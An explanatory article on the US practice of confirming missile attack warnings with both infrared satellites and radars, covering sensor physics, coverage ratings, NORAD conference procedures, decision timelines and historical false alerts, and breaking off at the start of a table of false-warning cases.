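# Dual phenomenology: confirming a missile attack warning with two kinds of sensor, and what machine-learning fusion does to it

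## The two-sensor rule and the sensors behind it

Dual phenomenology is the US practice of checking a suspected ballistic missile attack with two kinds of sensor that measure different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then bounce radio waves off the missile as it coasts towards its target. When the radar report agrees with the satellite report on the launch and the likely impact area, the officers assessing the warning have confirmation. Until then, they have a single report, which may have another explanation. They have little time, because an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from near the coast can arrive in about ten minutes.

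Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who looked into a pair of false alerts, gave an early public description of the two-step process in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the infrared signature of the burning motor, and radars then supply data that depend on a different physical phenomenon, the tracking of a solid object. Marsh (1985), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, defined dual phenomenology more tightly as the detection of the same launch by different types or families of sensors. This definition excludes detection by two sensors of the same family, as well as a satellite report of one event paired with a radar report of another.

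NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is the joint US and Canadian command whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. The most detailed public rulebook on missile warning is Strategic Instruction 534-16 (SI 534-16), written in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, goes through the instruction point by point and cautions that newer procedures may have replaced it. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command supplied missile warning to NORAD and the regional commands, and made the assessment itself if the responsible command could not. By December 2022, sensor data went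 to the warning centres of US Space Command and to NORAD, according to *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), Space Operations Command's mission directive for the units that run the sensors. The sensors, the processing computers and the links between them make up Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), the certified system that carries strategic missile warning to the president and other national leaders.

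The second sensor is useful only if its errors do not depend on the first sensor's errors. When no attack is under way, a false alarm from the satellites should not make a false alarm from the radars more likely, a property statisticians call conditional independence. Using sensors that rely on different physics does much to achieve this, but software that merges their data into one score can weaken it.

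### What kind of rule it is

The official texts support a narrower claim than the common account, which makes dual phenomenology a condition for nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom (2026) give that account in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an article on Chinese early warning. They write that the US military requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before it launches a retaliatory strike, but they cite no US document for this.

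Hart and Goldwater called dual detection a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. As a design feature, it gives a duty officer grounds to expect a second kind of evidence, but it does not specify what anyone must do when that evidence fails to arrive. Marsh counted dual phenomenology among the "decision rules" in her model of the warning system, but she placed it in the data-gathering half, before commanders decide anything. SI 534-16, in the passages that Hayes quotes, uses the idea to measure warning coverage, which reflects the system's capability "to provide dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM launches". By that definition, a region that only satellites can observe lacks full warning coverage, however good the satellites are.

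The Pentagon's own handbook is milder and describes the use of two sources as an aid. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the 2020 edition, two independent sources that use different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. The 2022 directive states more bluntly that infrared warning outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

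That last sentence matters more when read with the 2011 instruction, SI 534-16, which requires strategic missile warning to be unambiguous. If infrared data alone cannot make it so, the system in effect needs a second source before it can issue a warning that meets its own standard. This inference joins two documents eleven years apart, one of which may no longer apply, and neither draws it explicitly. It still seems the best reading of the rule, and it would make the rule a standard that a warning must meet before officers may treat it as unambiguous.

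Such a standard does not bind the president. The 2020 chapter requires the president's explicit authorisation for nuclear use and says the president will consider many factors and the advice of senior officials. Nothing in that chapter, the 1980 report, the 2022 directive or the published analysis of SI 534-16 makes a radar report a legal precondition for the order, or allows an officer to keep a warning from the president because only one sensor family has reported. The common account also does not cover retaliation after warheads have exploded, when nobody needs a forecast, or protective measures such as alerting bomber crews. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. That month, crews started their engines in response to data that no sensor had produced.

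Classified procedures may contain a stricter requirement. The newest of these official texts, the December 2022 directive, governs the units that operate the sensors and contains no rule on presidential decisions, so it cannot show whether a stricter requirement exists.

### How the two sensors work

The Defense Support Program (DSP) supplied US infrared warning from the early 1970s, and its last satellites flew until September 2026. Its design is the easiest to follow because the Air Force described it openly in AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a teaching text. A rocket's exhaust plume radiates strongly in the infrared. A telescope on the satellite, about 22,000 miles up, focuses that radiation on an array of more than 6,000 small detector cells. The telescope points slightly off the satellite's axis, and the whole satellite turns once every ten seconds, which sweeps the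 array across the visible face of the Earth. A cell that passes over a hot source produces an electrical signal proportional to the source's intensity. The satellite amplifies and digitises the signal, then transmits it to a ground station. Computers there pick out possible launches and generate messages for the warning centres, either automatically or after an operator has stepped in.

Each pass yields a brightness in kilowatts per steradian (power per unit of solid angle), a direction and a time. A motor that burns for three minutes crosses the array about eighteen times, enough to show how the source moves and how its brightness changes. Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1980 the system compared the result with signatures it had recorded from earlier Soviet missiles.

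A single satellite of this kind does not measure distance. It fixes the line on which a hot source lies but not the point along it, so the software must assume something about the missile's height to place it on a map. The measurement also stops when the motor burns out, so the satellite's estimate of the impact area is an extrapolation from the powered part of the flight.

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The Air Force brought PAVE PAWS radars into service on both coasts in 1980 to detect submarine-launched missiles. Each radar has two flat faces with about 1,800 small antennas per face. Computers time the signal from every antenna so that the waves reinforce one another in a chosen direction, and they can change that direction in milliseconds, whereas an older dish might need up to a minute to turn. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light,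 *c*, so an echo that returns after a delay *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2. At the radar's stated range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,560 km), the delay is 37 milliseconds. Distance and beam direction together give the object's position in three dimensions, and successive positions give its velocity.

Once the motor has stopped and the missile has left the atmosphere, its path depends almost entirely on gravity, so a computer can use a short radar track to calculate the launch point and the place and time of impact. Marsh lists these outputs for the early warning radars in Greenland and Alaska. The radar's estimate of the impact area is independent of the satellite's, so officers can compare the two.

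Waiting for radar confirmation causes a delay because the Earth's curve hides a missile from the radar early in its climb. A beam that leaves the radar horizontally is about 80 km above the ground after 1,000 km and about 670 km above it after 3,000 km, and the missile is at first below the beam. Marsh gave the detection time as two to five minutes after launch for the coastal radars to pick up an SLBM, and up to ten minutes for the northern radars to pick up an ICBM. The radar therefore observes a later part of the same flight, usually after the heat that the satellite measured has gone.

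### What each sensor can mistake for an attack

Other sources of heat can be mistaken for a missile in infrared satellite data. Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, give indications similar to a missile's. The 2011 instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise that sensors must separate from a real event, and Hayes adds aircraft afterburners. Forest fires and volcanic eruptions are also hot enough to register, and users of DSP data have found both with it (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

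A radar can mistake other objects for missiles because it detects any sufficiently large body that crosses its beam. In 1985 NORAD's space centre had more than 4,000 known objects in orbit to rule out. A satellite in a stable orbit is easy to recognise from the catalogue, but a spent rocket stage about to fall out of orbit is harder, because drag has changed its path and the new path may well meet the ground. In October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo generated a false launch and impact report after detecting one such stage.

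These mistakes seldom coincide. A forest fire puts nothing into space for a radar to track, and a dead rocket stage has no burning motor. A natural event would fool both kinds of sensor only if it flared like a motor at a plausible launch point and then, some minutes later, put a solid object on a matching ballistic path. Much of the protection comes from requiring the detections to match in place and time, because two unrelated false alarms within the same quarter of an hour are far more likely than two that point to the same launch.

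Using two kinds of sensor still does not rule out every false warning. A space launch or test flight has a real plume and a real body, so both kinds correctly report it, but their agreement shows only that something flew. Whether it threatens anyone has to be judged from its trajectory, and that can be unclear at first. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in training, and one generated what Hart and Goldwater called an "unusual threat fan". The sun may also interfere with both kinds of sensor, since glare can dazzle an infrared telescope and solar storms disturb the upper atmosphere and the radio signals that pass through it. According to Marsh, NORAD took reports from a solar centre as well as its space centre before it judged a warning, presumably for this reason. Errors can also arise after detection, in the computers and links that the sensors share,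 as happened in June 1980 because of a faulty chip.

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed launches but produces more reports of fires and reflections. SI 534-16 describes the relation between performance and anomalous reports as adjustable, but notes that the potential for anomalous reports never disappears. Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem. A second sensor family eases it, because designers can keep the infrared threshold low and rely on the radars to reject the additional false reports. This works only while the radar's classification does not itself depend on infrared data. Using a satellite report to tell the radar where to search does little harm, because the radar will still find no missile if that patch of sky is empty. But if the report also makes the radar's software more likely to classify a faint echo as a missile, an infrared error can help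 produce the radar report that appears to confirm it.

All this applies to ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers have weak infrared signatures, as Richter and Tom point out, and do not follow a predictable arc, so the pairing gives much less protection against mistaken reports of them.

### Coverage in red, yellow and green

Both kinds of sensor must be able to observe a missile's flight to confirm a warning. Under SI 534-16, the manager of each sensor system rates its coverage of a defined threat area as red (below 25 percent), yellow (25 to 74.9 percent) or green (75 percent or more). Infrared, radar and nuclear-detonation systems each receive a rating, and warning coverage is based on the infrared and radar ratings.

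An officer who reads two colour ratings off a status board, even two greens, cannot conclude from them that both kinds of sensor cover a particular launch area. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each cover 75 percent of the threat area. The part that both cover is 75 percent if their gaps coincide, but only 75 + 75 − 100 = 50 percent if the gaps do not overlap. With infrared coverage *I* and radar coverage *R* as fractions of the same area, the shared part is at most the smaller of the two and at least *I* + *R* − 1, or zero where that sum is negative. Two systems at the bottom of the yellow band, with 25 percent each, may therefore have no shared coverage. Hayes reports no formula by which the instruction combines the ratings.

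The same bounds indicate where new sensors would help. If satellites already cover the whole threat area, *I* equals 1 and the shared part equals *R*. More satellites may improve the first report in other ways, but they cannot enlarge the area where a second report is possible.

The colours measure how much of an area a system can observe, so they also leave out the quality of its reports. A green rating is possible even with a high rate of false alarms or with two reports that share a fault.

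### Stereo viewing and theatre warning

Two infrared satellites viewing one plume from different angles provide "stereo coverage". Each satellite establishes a line of sight, and the lines cross at the missile. This gives the missile's distance, which a single satellite does not provide, and improves estimates of its position, heading and type. Stereo coverage also exposes some errors, because glare that enters one telescope will probably miss the other, and a defect in one satellite's detectors does not affect the other satellite.

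Two satellites that detect the same heat source are still observing only one phenomenon. Both would correctly detect the heat from a large fire, but their agreement would not help identify its cause. The satellites also depend on shared equipment. In 2011 the Mission Control Station in Colorado merged their data into event reports, and only one such ground site could have the prime role at a time. An error in the prime site's software could affect the data from both satellites.

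Other terms can cause the same confusion. The 2022 directive describes each geostationary satellite of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to DSP, as "dual-sensor" because the satellite combines infrared sensors that operators can task with ones they cannot. The later DSP satellites had a "second color", meaning detectors for a second infrared band. Either feature improves the infrared report, but confirmation in Marsh's sense still has to come from another family of sensors.

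Stereo viewing is used mostly in theatre warning, which alerts forces and allies abroad to shorter-range missiles. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, theatre commanders adopted what SI 534-16 calls "assured" warning, in which operators report as fast as they can and everyone accepts that more of the reports will be false. Taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm compared with being struck without warning. The harm from a false strategic warning has no such limit, so the same instruction requires strategic warning to be unambiguous.

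The Theater Event System, which delivers the fast reports, is not part of ITW/AA, but in 2011 both drew on the same satellites and the same control station. Their criteria for a green rating differ. For the DSP sensors, a theatre area of interest is green only with 100 percent stereo infrared coverage, while a strategic sensor system is green at 75 percent coverage by that system alone. A green rating or a "verified" launch from the theatre network adds no radar evidence to a strategic assessment. The instruction treats labelling a theatre missile as an early warning event, or the reverse, as a reporting error because the two labels trigger different actions higher up.

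### Detonation sensors as a third source

Other sensors detect nuclear explosions. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* counts them as part of attack warning, along with long-range radars and infrared satellites, and SI 534-16 includes the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System, whose sensors are in space. DSP satellites carried nuclear radiation detectors. In 2022, Space Operations Command planned for its next mobile ground stations to receive detonation data directly from GPS satellites.

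Since these sensors rely on a third physical principle, they could in principle confirm an infrared report. The 2020 handbook chapter does not rule this out, because it mentions radar and infrared only as examples of two physical principles. But detonation sensors detect nothing until a warhead explodes, which is too late to confirm the warning of that warhead. They could be more useful in a mixed attack of SLBMs and ICBMs. Marsh estimated that the first explosion above the atmosphere could come no sooner than seven minutes after an SLBM launch. ICBMs launched at the same moment would then still be about twenty minutes from impact, and a report of the explosion would be strong evidence about them.

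SI 534-16 gives the detonation sensors a colour rating but leaves them out of its definition of warning coverage. It also requires an assessment of every detonation, whatever officers have concluded about earlier missiles or explosions. This requirement is sensible because an explosion shows that a weapon has gone off but doesn't by itself show who sent it or how.

### The network in October 2026

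On 1 October 2026 Albon reported that the Space Force had retired the last two DSP infrared satellites after an exercise in early September and moved them to a graveyard orbit. The programme launched 23 satellites between 1970 and 2007. SBIRS continues the work with six geostationary satellites and four sensors in highly elliptical orbits, according to Fakti's news summary *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*. The first satellites of the next generation, Next-Gen OPIR ("overhead persistent infrared"), are due for launch in the coming months, also according to the summary. That schedule may slip, as the AU Space Primer expected the first geostationary SBIRS launch in 2004 and it took place in 2011.

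For now, retiring DSP leaves less variety among the warning satellites. Until September, two generations with different designs were in orbit. Now, if the SBIRS satellites share a flaw, there is no older design to fall back on. The Space Force had prepared the ground stations for the change. In 2022, the mobile stations meant to keep warning going through a nuclear war still took their data directly from DSP. Their replacement works with SBIRS, and Hayes cites an April 2025 Space Force announcement that it had accepted the new system for operations.

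The radars have changed in another way. The table follows the six sites whose radars belonged to ITW/AA in 2022.

| Site | 2003 (AU Space Primer) | 2011 (Hayes on SI 534-16) | 2022 (Space Operations Command) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Cod, Massachusetts | AN/FPS-123 | AN/FPS-123 | Upgraded (AN/FPS-132) |
| Beale, California | AN/FPS-123 | Upgraded | Upgraded (AN/FPS-132) |
| Clear, Alaska | Older detection and tracking radars, with a replacement planned | AN/FPS-123 | Upgraded (AN/FPS-132) |
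| Thule, Greenland | AN/FPS-123 | Upgraded | Upgraded (AN/FPS-132) |
| Fylingdales, United Kingdom | AN/FPS-126 | Upgraded | Upgraded (AN/FPS-132) |
| Cavalier, North Dakota | PARCS | PARCS | PARCS |

PARCS, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System, is left over from an anti-missile programme that the Army shut down in 1976. The upgrade added missile defence at the other five sites, where the radars now search for, classify and locate targets for interceptors. Their missile warning function did not change, according to SI 534-16. Better tracks may well make the predicted impact point more precise, which would help an officer who has to compare it with the satellite's prediction. The upgrade added no radars at new sites.

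Two further radars do not count as additional warning sensors. Hart and Goldwater listed Cobra Dane, on Shemya Island in Alaska, as a missile warning sensor in 1980, but the 2022 directive exempts it from the ITW/AA mission and assigns it to missile defence, the tracking of space objects and technical intelligence. The new Long Range Discrimination Radar, at Clear, is meant to tell warheads from other objects in mid-flight. The directive assigns it to missile defence and space surveillance, and Clear already has a warning radar.

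The radar network has shrunk in the south. In 1980, two older radars in Florida covered missile launches from the Gulf of Mexico. Two more PAVE PAWS sites opened in 1987, one in the south-east and one in the south-west, but both had closed by 1995, and equipment from one went to Clear. The 2022 directive lists no warning radar on or near the Gulf. If an infrared sensor reported a launch from there, there might be no radar in a position to confirm it, unless a sensor not listed in the directive covers the area.

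On this evidence, the new investment mainly strengthens the infrared side. More and better satellites should give an earlier and more precise first report, and they make the loss of any one satellite less serious. They don't enlarge the area where confirmation is possible, because radar coverage limits that area.

Infrared satellites that follow a missile after its motor has burned out would complicate this judgment. The Air Force already envisioned such a system in 2003, with satellites in low orbit for precise mid-flight tracking. They would supply a trajectory, which is the radar's main contribution, and they would track a cool body rather than a hot plume. That physical difference might justify some credit as a separate check. But the detectors would still be infrared, and their data could well pass through the same ground system as the launch report. Calling them a second family would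 therefore require evidence about shared faults, which a new orbit alone would not provide.

Confirmation depends on six fixed sites whose locations are publicly known. Hart and Goldwater assumed in 1980 that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors early in an attack.

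## From first detection to assessment

In the early 1980s a warning of missile attack could pass through three conference calls, each with more senior people on the line. Duty officers at the command posts held the first, the missile display conference, to work out what a sensor had picked up. The second, the threat assessment conference, added senior officers and could start measures to protect the forces. The third, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by 1985. Hart and Goldwater described this sequence in 1980, and Marsh added timings in 1985. Both accounts describe Cold War practice, and official texts from 2011 onwards use other names for the conferences.

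### From the satellite to the command posts

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a hot source over a Soviet missile field. In Marsh's account, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch within 30 seconds. The initial report follows over the next minute and a half, with a probable launch point and a direction. An operator at the ground station can reject the report as false if they suspect a natural cause from experience or if the computer's output looks wrong. Otherwise a message goes to the command posts. This step takes longer when there is doubt, because the system may hold a report while it works out whether the source is natural or a launch, and a duty officer may call the ground station about it.

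About two and a half minutes after launch, the system has labelled the event a threat or no threat, based on where the missile seems to be heading. Hayes quotes the 2011 instruction, SI 534-16, which defined a missile threat broadly as any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies.

Four command posts watched for these messages in 1980: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so for a submarine-launched missile each post had two computations to compare. All the other radars reported only to NORAD, so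 for an ICBM the other three posts received the confirming radar data only after NORAD's computers had processed them, even though the radar itself was independent of the satellite.

NORAD's Missile Warning Center then telephones the sensor site and asks whether its display shows the same launch. The space and solar centres also report, and the Intelligence Center adds anything it knows, such as a scheduled test. If the site's display is blank, the warning goes no further and NORAD's operators look for a fault in their own equipment.

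Marsh calls the site's reply a confirmation, a term easily confused with confirmation by a second kind of sensor. The call to the site checks that the message at NORAD matches what the sensor reported, so it can reveal errors that arise between the two but not a mistake by the sensor. The radar at Mount Hebo generated the false report of October 1979, so checking its display could hardly have revealed the error.

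### The missile display conference

Any of the four duty officers could open a missile display conference, and by the mid-1980s doing so was a standard reaction to a launch. Lt. Col. Richard Cammarota wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon centre started the conference while NORAD's command director was contacting the sensor sites. The duty officers had to decide whether the event threatened North America, using their own displays, NORAD's analysis and the sites' replies.

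Marsh allowed about two minutes for this if no information conflicted and everyone readily agreed. That seems realistic for an easy case. During a false alert on 6 June 1980, the Pentagon centre opened a display conference at 19:51 and the conference closed at 19:53, according to a declassified timeline from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government records.

The NORAD commander ended the conference by judging whether the data showed a threat. If the cause was natural, such as a solar reflection, he declared no threat. A foreign test launch went through the same procedure as an unknown missile, even when the Intelligence Center had given notice of it. Once the track pointed to open ocean, the conference closed without a further call, though the sensors kept following the missile for intelligence purposes.

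Strategic Air Command could take some protective measures without a threat assessment conference. It had authority to launch its bombers to save them from destruction on the ground, since they would fly to holding positions and could be recalled. On 6 June some bomber crews started their engines even though the false indications never led to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day. The command then changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare the data arriving directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD before alerting the crews.

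### The threat assessment conference

According to Marsh, if the site's report agrees with the data at NORAD, the commander calls a threat assessment conference whether or not a second family of sensors has detected anything. A common simplification of dual phenomenology instead has senior officers assess a launch only after satellites have detected it and radars have confirmed it.

Her own timings make this almost unavoidable. The display conference cannot begin until the system has labelled the launch, two and a half minutes into the flight. That conference takes two minutes and the threat assessment conference that follows takes one, so they end at five and a half minutes, the earliest she expects the second detection. Both could be over before any radar detects the missile.

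There is good reason to hold the conference without waiting. It brings in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers to judge the nature and size of the threat and to direct first steps that help forces survive. One such step, preparing bombers for take-off, is easy to reverse if the warning proves false, but delaying it by several minutes in a real attack could mean losing the bombers.

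A real missile with an uncertain destination can prompt this conference, as in the Kuril Islands launches of March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the "fan" of one missile, the area it seemed able to reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon centre convened the conference in response to that estimate. Nobody doubted that the missile existed. The officers needed a better track to tell where it was heading, which a second sensor's report of the same launch would not by itself have given them.

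News of these conferences could reach the White House before the president was on the line. During the Mount Hebo alarm, the Pentagon centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

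Practice was looser than Marsh's outline, in which the NORAD commander moves the warning from one conference to the next. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close a false alert and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as it normally did for such a conference, and took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Anyone designing a confirmation procedure should therefore find out which actions each type of conference triggers automatically, whatever its members conclude.

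### Low and high confidence

Detection by a second kind of sensor can change the level of confidence the NORAD commander reports. According to Marsh, the commander has at least low confidence that the threat is real when a site reports launch and impact points that closely agree with the data at NORAD. He reports high confidence when more than one family of sensors has detected the launch and the predicted impact is on friendly territory.

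Matching the two reports takes judgment. If a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different spots, the display may show two launches. Four or five missiles can look like thirty, especially if there is debris. Marsh says the launch and impact points must agree approximately, but she doesn't specify how close in distance or time two reports must be to count as the same event. An officer comparing the reports would need those limits in advance.

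A second source was not always required before acting. Cammarota wrote that no significant action occurred until a source other than the satellites had verified the sighting, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not say how much evidence was substantial. Marsh's observation that a massive launch is easier to judge than a single missile suggests that Cammarota meant a large raid. But a raid's apparent size is weak protection against a false alarm. In November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a mass raid that consisted entirely of simulated data.

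Marsh tied the confidence grades to launch policy. In 1985 she described US policy as launch-under-attack, under which the country would fire some of its threatened ICBMs only after a high-confidence assessment. Under launch-on-warning, which she said the country had not adopted, low confidence would be enough. The president would make the decision in either case. She also thought a submarine attack might force the president to decide on a low-confidence report, so even in her account the policy did not guarantee that a second report would arrive before the decision.

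Her thesis is inconsistent about the last conference, the missile attack conference. In one passage the NORAD commander convenes it if he has high confidence. In another he convenes it and reports either high or low confidence to the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote only that the conference follows "if the threat persists". The second version fits that wording better, and only that version gives the president any time when radar confirmation of a submarine launch comes late. The conference had never met, so no actual case could show which version officers would have followed.

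With the president and all the senior personnel on the line, the missile attack conference would have turned from assessing the attack to choosing a response. The warning could still be discredited at this stage if the sensors stopped detecting the object or the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. In Marsh's example, a warning predicts impact in ten minutes. If the officers are still deliberating after fifteen, there was probably no launch.

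### The minutes that remain

Marsh's timeline allows two minutes for the first detection and 30 seconds for the system to evaluate it. The second detection takes another three to seven minutes, depending on the trajectory and on which radar picks up the missile, so it comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. The commander then needs about 30 seconds to assess it. Executing a launch order takes at least three minutes, because staff must encrypt and send the order and the missile crews must decode it, check that it is genuine and unlock their weapons. Marsh thought six minutes more realistic, to allow for shock and confusion.

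The table applies these figures to a 30-minute ICBM flight and a 12-minute SLBM flight. All values are in minutes, and a negative number means the deadline has passed.

| Time left | ICBM, radar at 5.5 | ICBM, radar at 9.5 | SLBM, radar at 5.5 | SLBM, radar at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the second sensor detects the missile | 24.5 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| After the commander's assessment | 24 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
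| For the president, with 3 minutes to execute an order | 21 | 17 | 3 | −1 |
| For the president, with 6 minutes to execute an order | 18 | 14 | 0 | −4 |

Marsh's summary table gives 24.5 to 27.5 minutes for the second detection of an ICBM. The higher figure must be a mistake, since 27.5 minutes remain when the system has only just evaluated the satellite report. Her text supports the values above.

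In an ICBM attack, the president has time to wait for radar confirmation. Marsh adds half a minute for convening the last conference, so the president joins 6.5 minutes after launch and has 20.5 minutes to decide. If the radar is slow and the commander reports at 6.5 minutes anyway, the president still has 20.5 minutes but works from a low-confidence assessment. Waiting for the radar at 9.5 minutes leaves 17.5 minutes by her reckoning, and losing three minutes is a small sacrifice for a second source.

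Waiting for radar can use up all the available time when the missile is launched from a submarine. An order that takes three minutes to execute must go out by the ninth minute of a 12-minute flight, and the slower radar report arrives half a minute after that. The flight times used here are also the longest in her ranges, which are 25 to 30 minutes for ICBMs and 9 to 12 for SLBMs. On a nine-minute flight, even the faster radar report leaves no time (9 − 5.5 − 0.5 − 3 = 0). A depressed trajectory, which is flatter than normal, delays radar detection further because the missile stays below the radar's view for longer.

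The submarine figures may be too pessimistic. Marsh writes elsewhere in the thesis that the coastal radars detect an SLBM two to five minutes after launch, yet her timeline uses 5.5 to 9.5 minutes for both kinds of missile. Processing may explain part of the gap, since each point on the timeline marks the end of an analysis, not the first echo. Even if the radar's report were complete at five minutes, the president would have only 3.5 minutes of a 12-minute flight, or 30 seconds of a nine-minute one, to join a call, hear an assessment and choose a response.

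The deadline in these calculations is the last moment to launch land-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. The military can send bombers up earlier on its own authority, and a president may wait until after impact to give any order. The shortage of time therefore matters most if the policy is to fire the land-based missiles before they can be destroyed.

### How often the conferences met

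NORAD supplied Marsh with the number of conferences for seven years. Her figures for 1979 match those that Hart and Goldwater had published earlier.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
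| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In 1983 duty officers held about nine routine conferences a day and about five a week on possible threats. Sensitive detectors produced stray detections that someone had to evaluate, and this accounted for most of the routine conferences. NORAD also called a routine conference when it moved or reconfigured a sensor, because the change might produce unusual data. Hart and Goldwater found that all 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 were called for one of these two reasons. Equipment failures were another, much smaller source of false information. NORAD's spokesmen put them at two or three a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

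The number of conferences on possible threats more than tripled between 1979 and 1983. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, which operators had to keep calibrating and testing, to more Soviet missile tests, and to new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for convening a conference. The new criteria alone make the yearly counts unreliable for comparing the danger from one year to the next.

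Over the seven years the duty officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, which led to six threat assessment conferences, all between 1978 and 1980. At the 1977 to 1980 rate, the 659 conferences of the next three years would have led to about twelve more, but there were none. Marsh suggests this was partly because NORAD had begun to stop the process before a threat assessment conference when the sensor site had nothing on its display. The absence of these conferences therefore cannot by itself show that the sensors had improved.

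She also writes that in all six cases the site had no indication of a launch. That cannot be right for at least two of the four cases that Hart and Goldwater describe, because at Mount Hebo the site's own radar produced the report, and in March 1980 the missiles were real. Checking with the site would have stopped the alarms that began in NORAD's computers, but probably not the Mount Hebo or March 1980 alarms.

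### Conferences since 2011

In the passages of SI 534-16 that Hayes quotes, a group in NORAD's command centre called the Missile and Space Domain is responsible for taking part in the "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. It uses information from all sources to work out the characteristics of an attack, correlate the reports and recommend an assessment to the NORAD commander. The commander assesses only attacks on North America. Other regional commanders provide updates on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas.

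Judging by their names, the first conference seems to have replaced the missile display conference, and the second the threat assessment conference. Hayes does not report this, and the older procedure had three conferences, while only two are named in these passages. It is not publicly known whether a separate call now brings in the president.

*What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) describes the National Event Conference, drawing on unclassified paragraphs of the Joint Chiefs' 2012 volume on emergency conferences. The Pentagon manages the conference, which brings together government agencies and military commands worldwide over an urgent national event. NORAD takes part through the command centre it shares with US Northern Command. DeGering, who worked at NORAD, was writing about cyber attack and does not list the members for a missile event.

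He does reproduce the criteria for a cyber attack, under which the head of US Cyber Command must give one of four answers. YES means a verified attack has occurred, is occurring or is imminent. CONCERN means an attack may be in progress or imminent and protective measures may be warranted. NO rules out a verified attack, and PENDING means there is too little information to judge yet.

Missile warning may well use a similar scale. In its rule on nuclear detonations, SI 534-16 mentions earlier "strategic missile events" that officers have assessed as YES, so at least that answer existed for missiles in 2011. A satellite report without radar confirmation might fall under CONCERN, much as such reports received low confidence in the 1980s, but this is a guess based on the cyber wording. Neither Hayes nor DeGering reports a public rule that requires a second sensor family for a YES on a missile,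 or explains how the four answers relate to high and low confidence.

SI 534-16 describes the First Detect First Report conference, which is used for theatre warning, more fully than any other call. The conference links the units that detect shorter-range missiles with the Missile Warning Center and the commands at risk. The detecting unit opens the call and states the country of launch and, where local procedure requires it, the areas at risk. The centre then summarises the event and polls the participants, any of whom may leave if they have more urgent work. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile message, to prevent accidental reports, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. Neither action involves a second sensor, so a "two-action" release does not confirm the launch.

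The routine of alert and assessment continues. KKTV's *Missile alert sounds during interview at NORAD headquarters* (2018) reported that three loud beeps and a burst of telephone calls interrupted an interview there in September 2018. Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy explained that the team behind him was determining whether the event threatened the homeland. The event was a launch in the Middle East that never endangered the United States.

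Hayes found no current public figures comparable to Marsh's, so it is not known how often such events now lead to a conference. He cites a 2025 video for the figure of six to 20 missiles in a typical quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, but that is a count of missiles, and a single conference could cover several of them or none.

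## False warnings and how they were exposed

A second kind of sensor can expose a false warning if the first sensor, or the site that interprets its data, made the mistake. A fault further along, in computers or links that handle both sensors' reports, requires a different check. The table therefore sorts the documented cases by where the error entered. Its third column lists only sensors that actually reported an attack, even if displays showed reports from others.

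| Case | Point of error | Sensor families that reported an attack | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
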